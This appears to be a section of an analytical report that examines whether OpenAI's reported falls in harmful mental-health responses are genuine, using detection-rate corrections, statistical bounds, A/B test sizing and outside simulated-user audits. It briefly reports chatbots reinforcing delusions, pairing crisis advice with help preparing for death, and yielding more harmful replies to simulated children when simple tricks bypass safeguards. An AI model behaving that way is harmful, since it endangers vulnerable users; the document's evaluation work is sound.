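Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, instead of August's GPT-5. If their ratings and the production figures measured the same thing, August's GPT-5 would have failed 1.7 times as often as GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis and mania (0.61 / 0.35) and 2.9 times as often in those about emotional reliance (0.58 / 0.20). The two measures more likely cover different conversations and count different failures.

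The clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of responses. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, since two people who each marked a random 16% of responses as undesirable would agree on 73% of them. But if the disagreements are random mistakes, the clinicians' figures may understate the improvement. Suppose each clinician has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, which would produce agreement of about 75%. If each marks 50% of GPT-4o's responses and 30.5% of the new model's as undesirable, the measured fall is 39%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gives true rates of 50% and 22%, a fall of 56%. But if clinicians disagree about what a good response is, Y has no agreed true value for a correction to recover.

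### What the formulas can say

Correcting for unreported harms requires only the ratio of the new model's measured failure rate to the old model's, which is 0.35 for a 65% fall and 0.20 for an 80% fall. Dividing this ratio by the relative detection rate gives the true ratio. The relative detection rate is the share of the new model's failures that OpenAI's system detects, divided by the same share for the old model.

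| Relative detection rate | True change if the measured fall is 65% | True change if the measured fall is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −65% | −80% |
| 70% | −50% | −71% |
| 50% | −30% | −60% |
| 35% | 0 | −43% |
| 20% | +75% | 0 |

The 65% falls would therefore reflect no real improvement if the system detected the new model's failures 35% as often as the old model's. The same is true of the 80% fall if the system detected them 20% as often.

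The break-even factors for hidden differences between users are 1 / 0.35, or 2.9, and 1 / 0.20, or 5. Such differences are possible because OpenAI does not say whether the two versions served randomly chosen users at the same time. A simple comparison of August with October would also pick up seasonal changes in use, such as students returning to school. Smaller detection errors and hidden differences can also combine. With a relative detection rate of 70%, the 65% fall shrinks to 50%, and a hidden factor of 2 would explain the rest.

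Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the ends of Manski's worst-case range, because that requires each version's failure rate and the share of conversations it served. The failure rates also determine how many failures the update prevented. A 65% fall prevents 65 failures per 1,000 sensitive conversations if the old rate was 10%, but only 6.5 if it was 1%.

The Balke-Pearl bounds require a randomized offer and counts of who used which version. For missing conversations, the most important number is the share that OpenAI could not review. If that share was 20% for both versions, a 65% fall would be canceled if the new version failed about 8 times as often in the missing conversations as in the reviewable ones, and the old version about one-eighth as often. If the share was 50%, a factor of about 3 in each direction would be enough.

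### The case for the claim and the case against it

All nine figures in the table of measures point in the same direction, and no single flaw easily explains them all. Differences between users cannot affect the automated tests, because both versions received the same conversations. A faulty detector could not have affected the clinicians' judgments, because they assessed the responses themselves. The production figures could point in the wrong direction only if detection had dropped to about a third of its former level in two areas and a fifth in the other, or if users had changed a great deal within two months.

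But the nine figures are not independent. OpenAI used the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance, so the remaining failures may be of kinds the taxonomies describe badly. Soon after the announcement, Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified problematic exchanges, and that it was unclear how independent the clinicians were. OpenAI also decided which results to publish.

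Some evidence suggests that newer models' failures are harder to recognize. In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce tested chatbots on simulated users in crisis. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on the results, helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same response, for example when a model urges a user to seek support and also helps with practical preparations for death. Older models more often produced the harmful part alone. A grader that gives too much weight to a hotline number would pass some of the newer models' harmful responses, which would lower the relative detection rate.

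An improvement is likely, but its size is much less certain. A change of style easily misled the AI judges that Eiras and colleagues tested, so a relative detection rate of 70% would not be surprising. That alone would lower the estimated reduction from 65% to 50%.

### OpenAI's later measurements

OpenAI does have randomized data. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports failures measured during A/B tests, which give some users a new version while others keep the old one. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model in the automated tests but slightly better in the A/B test. On emotional reliance, it did somewhat worse than the October model in both, though still better than the August version. OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the A/B results for GPT-5.1 Instant and gave no counts.

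The usual sample-size formula shows why the error bars were wide. Suppose 0.15% of users have a conversation about suicide in a given week and 10% of them get a failing response (the 10% is invented). A one-week test would need about 170,000 users per group to detect a 65% fall, and about 10 million to detect a 10% change. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, so an A/B test with 170,000 users per group could have checked the October claim directly using a tiny fraction of them.

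In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* reported no observed increase in undesirable responses during online experiments. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how large an increase the experiments could have detected. OpenAI also said it would investigate disparities between its online and offline results. By then, its offline tests used simulated users who reacted to the model's replies, and OpenAI scored every reply in a conversation instead of only the last.

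The same month, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) states that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in those involving harm to others. When the signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52% respectively. All four figures come from internal tests of difficult cases, and they measure the rise in safe responses, not the fall in failures. If the 50% is a relative increase, safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60%, which cuts failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which cuts them by three quarters. The summaries also make one conversation depend on earlier ones, so a future evaluation should probably compare accounts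 instead of conversations.

The next figures may come from a Community Safety Report that OpenAI has promised for early 2027. It will cover the second half of 2026, including violence prevention and the effectiveness of safeguards, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026). When OpenAI announced the report in October, it also disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline, so the count has the denominator problem that Santoro describes.

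### Outside tests with simulated users

Outsiders cannot see ChatGPT's logs, so most of them test models by writing prompts or having an AI model play a user. Transluce had 157 simulated users hold more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants from several developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and other older models. This is evidence that models have improved, although Transluce could test the older ones only through the developer API, where they may have behaved differently than in the app.

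Simulated users allow a comparison that logs do not, because the same invented person can talk to both models and, unlike a replayed transcript, react to each reply. But the average result depends on the testers' mix of users, which may differ from ChatGPT's. Suppose a safeguard cuts failures from 20% to 2% when a user is openly suicidal but only from 20% to 18% when the signs are subtle. A test with equal numbers of both would show a 50% fall in failures. If subtle cases make up 90% of real conversations, the true fall is 18%. The safeguard's effect probably does differ between the two kinds of case, because Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six major models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than murkier cases. That finding comes from tests by the company Mpathic, which used role plays designed by clinicians.

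How hard the simulated user tries also matters. Unlike real users, one of the simulated users in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) follows instructions to act depressed and lonely and gradually turn the chatbot into a main source of emotional support. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarized a test by the campaign group CCDH, in which 41% of responses to simulated children were harmful, or 82% with simple tricks to get around the safeguards. Neither figure estimates how often real children receive harmful responses, which would require knowing what they ask and how many use such tricks.

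Even an identical set of prompts before and after a change can miss how a safeguard works in practice. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers ran the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teenage version in August. Some protections held and others got worse, and after the launch ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. New accounts produced no alerts to parents even when testers explicitly discussed suicide, but accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did. A test on new accounts alone would have missed the alerts entirely. (The institute takes some of its funding from makers of the technologies it evaluates.)

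These outside tests therefore cannot confirm or refute the 65% and 80% figures. They are better at finding kinds of failure that OpenAI's taxonomies may overlook, such as help with a farewell note. OpenAI's deployment simulation, by contrast, keeps the real mix of requests but not users' later reactions.

### The numbers that developers would need to publish

A few totals for each version of the model would make most of the missing calculations possible without revealing what any user wrote.

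| What to publish for each version | What outsiders could then calculate |
|---|---|
| Conversations served, sensitive conversations found and failures found | Absolute effects and worst-case bounds |
| Release dates and, for A/B tests, failures by version offered and version used | The effect of the offer and Balke-Pearl bounds |
| Share of conversations that reviewers could not open, by reason | Bounds for missing conversations |
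| The detector's sensitivity and specificity in a blind audit, with sample sizes | Corrections for missed and false reports |
| Failures in old and new responses under one fixed taxonomy | A comparison unaffected by changing definitions |

A much smaller developer has come close to publishing some of this. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Slingshot AI, audited 20,000 conversations with the company's mental-health chatbot, Ash. An AI judge looked for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and clinicians read the conversations it flagged that Ash's own safety classifier had missed, confirming 80 cases. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of these, leaving 3 failures.

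Clinicians also labelled 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. They found 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, all of which the judge had flagged. With only 6 cases, the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Stamatis and colleagues therefore divide 3 by 0.54 and estimate between 3 and about 5.5 failures in 20,000 conversations. This assumes that the judge detects risk as reliably in conversations where the chatbot failed as in others. The chatbot gave crisis resources in all 6 cases, but with so few cases, the failure rate among conversations that involve such risk could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

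The same audit would be harder at OpenAI. About 1% of the random conversations with Ash involved suicide or self-harm, compared with 0.05% of ChatGPT's messages. Reviewers would have to read 120,000 random messages to find 60 that involved suicide or self-harm, and 600,000 to find 60 that involved psychosis or mania, so OpenAI would need to use its detector to select most of the sample.

Checking only whether the failure rate fell would take less work, as in the audit of the running example. If the recorded rates were 1% in August and 0.35% in October, clinicians would need to read about 460 sensitive October conversations that OpenAI's system had marked as compliant and find no failures. Because clinicians disagree on about a quarter of responses, OpenAI would have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, for instance a response that at least two of three clinicians judge to be one.
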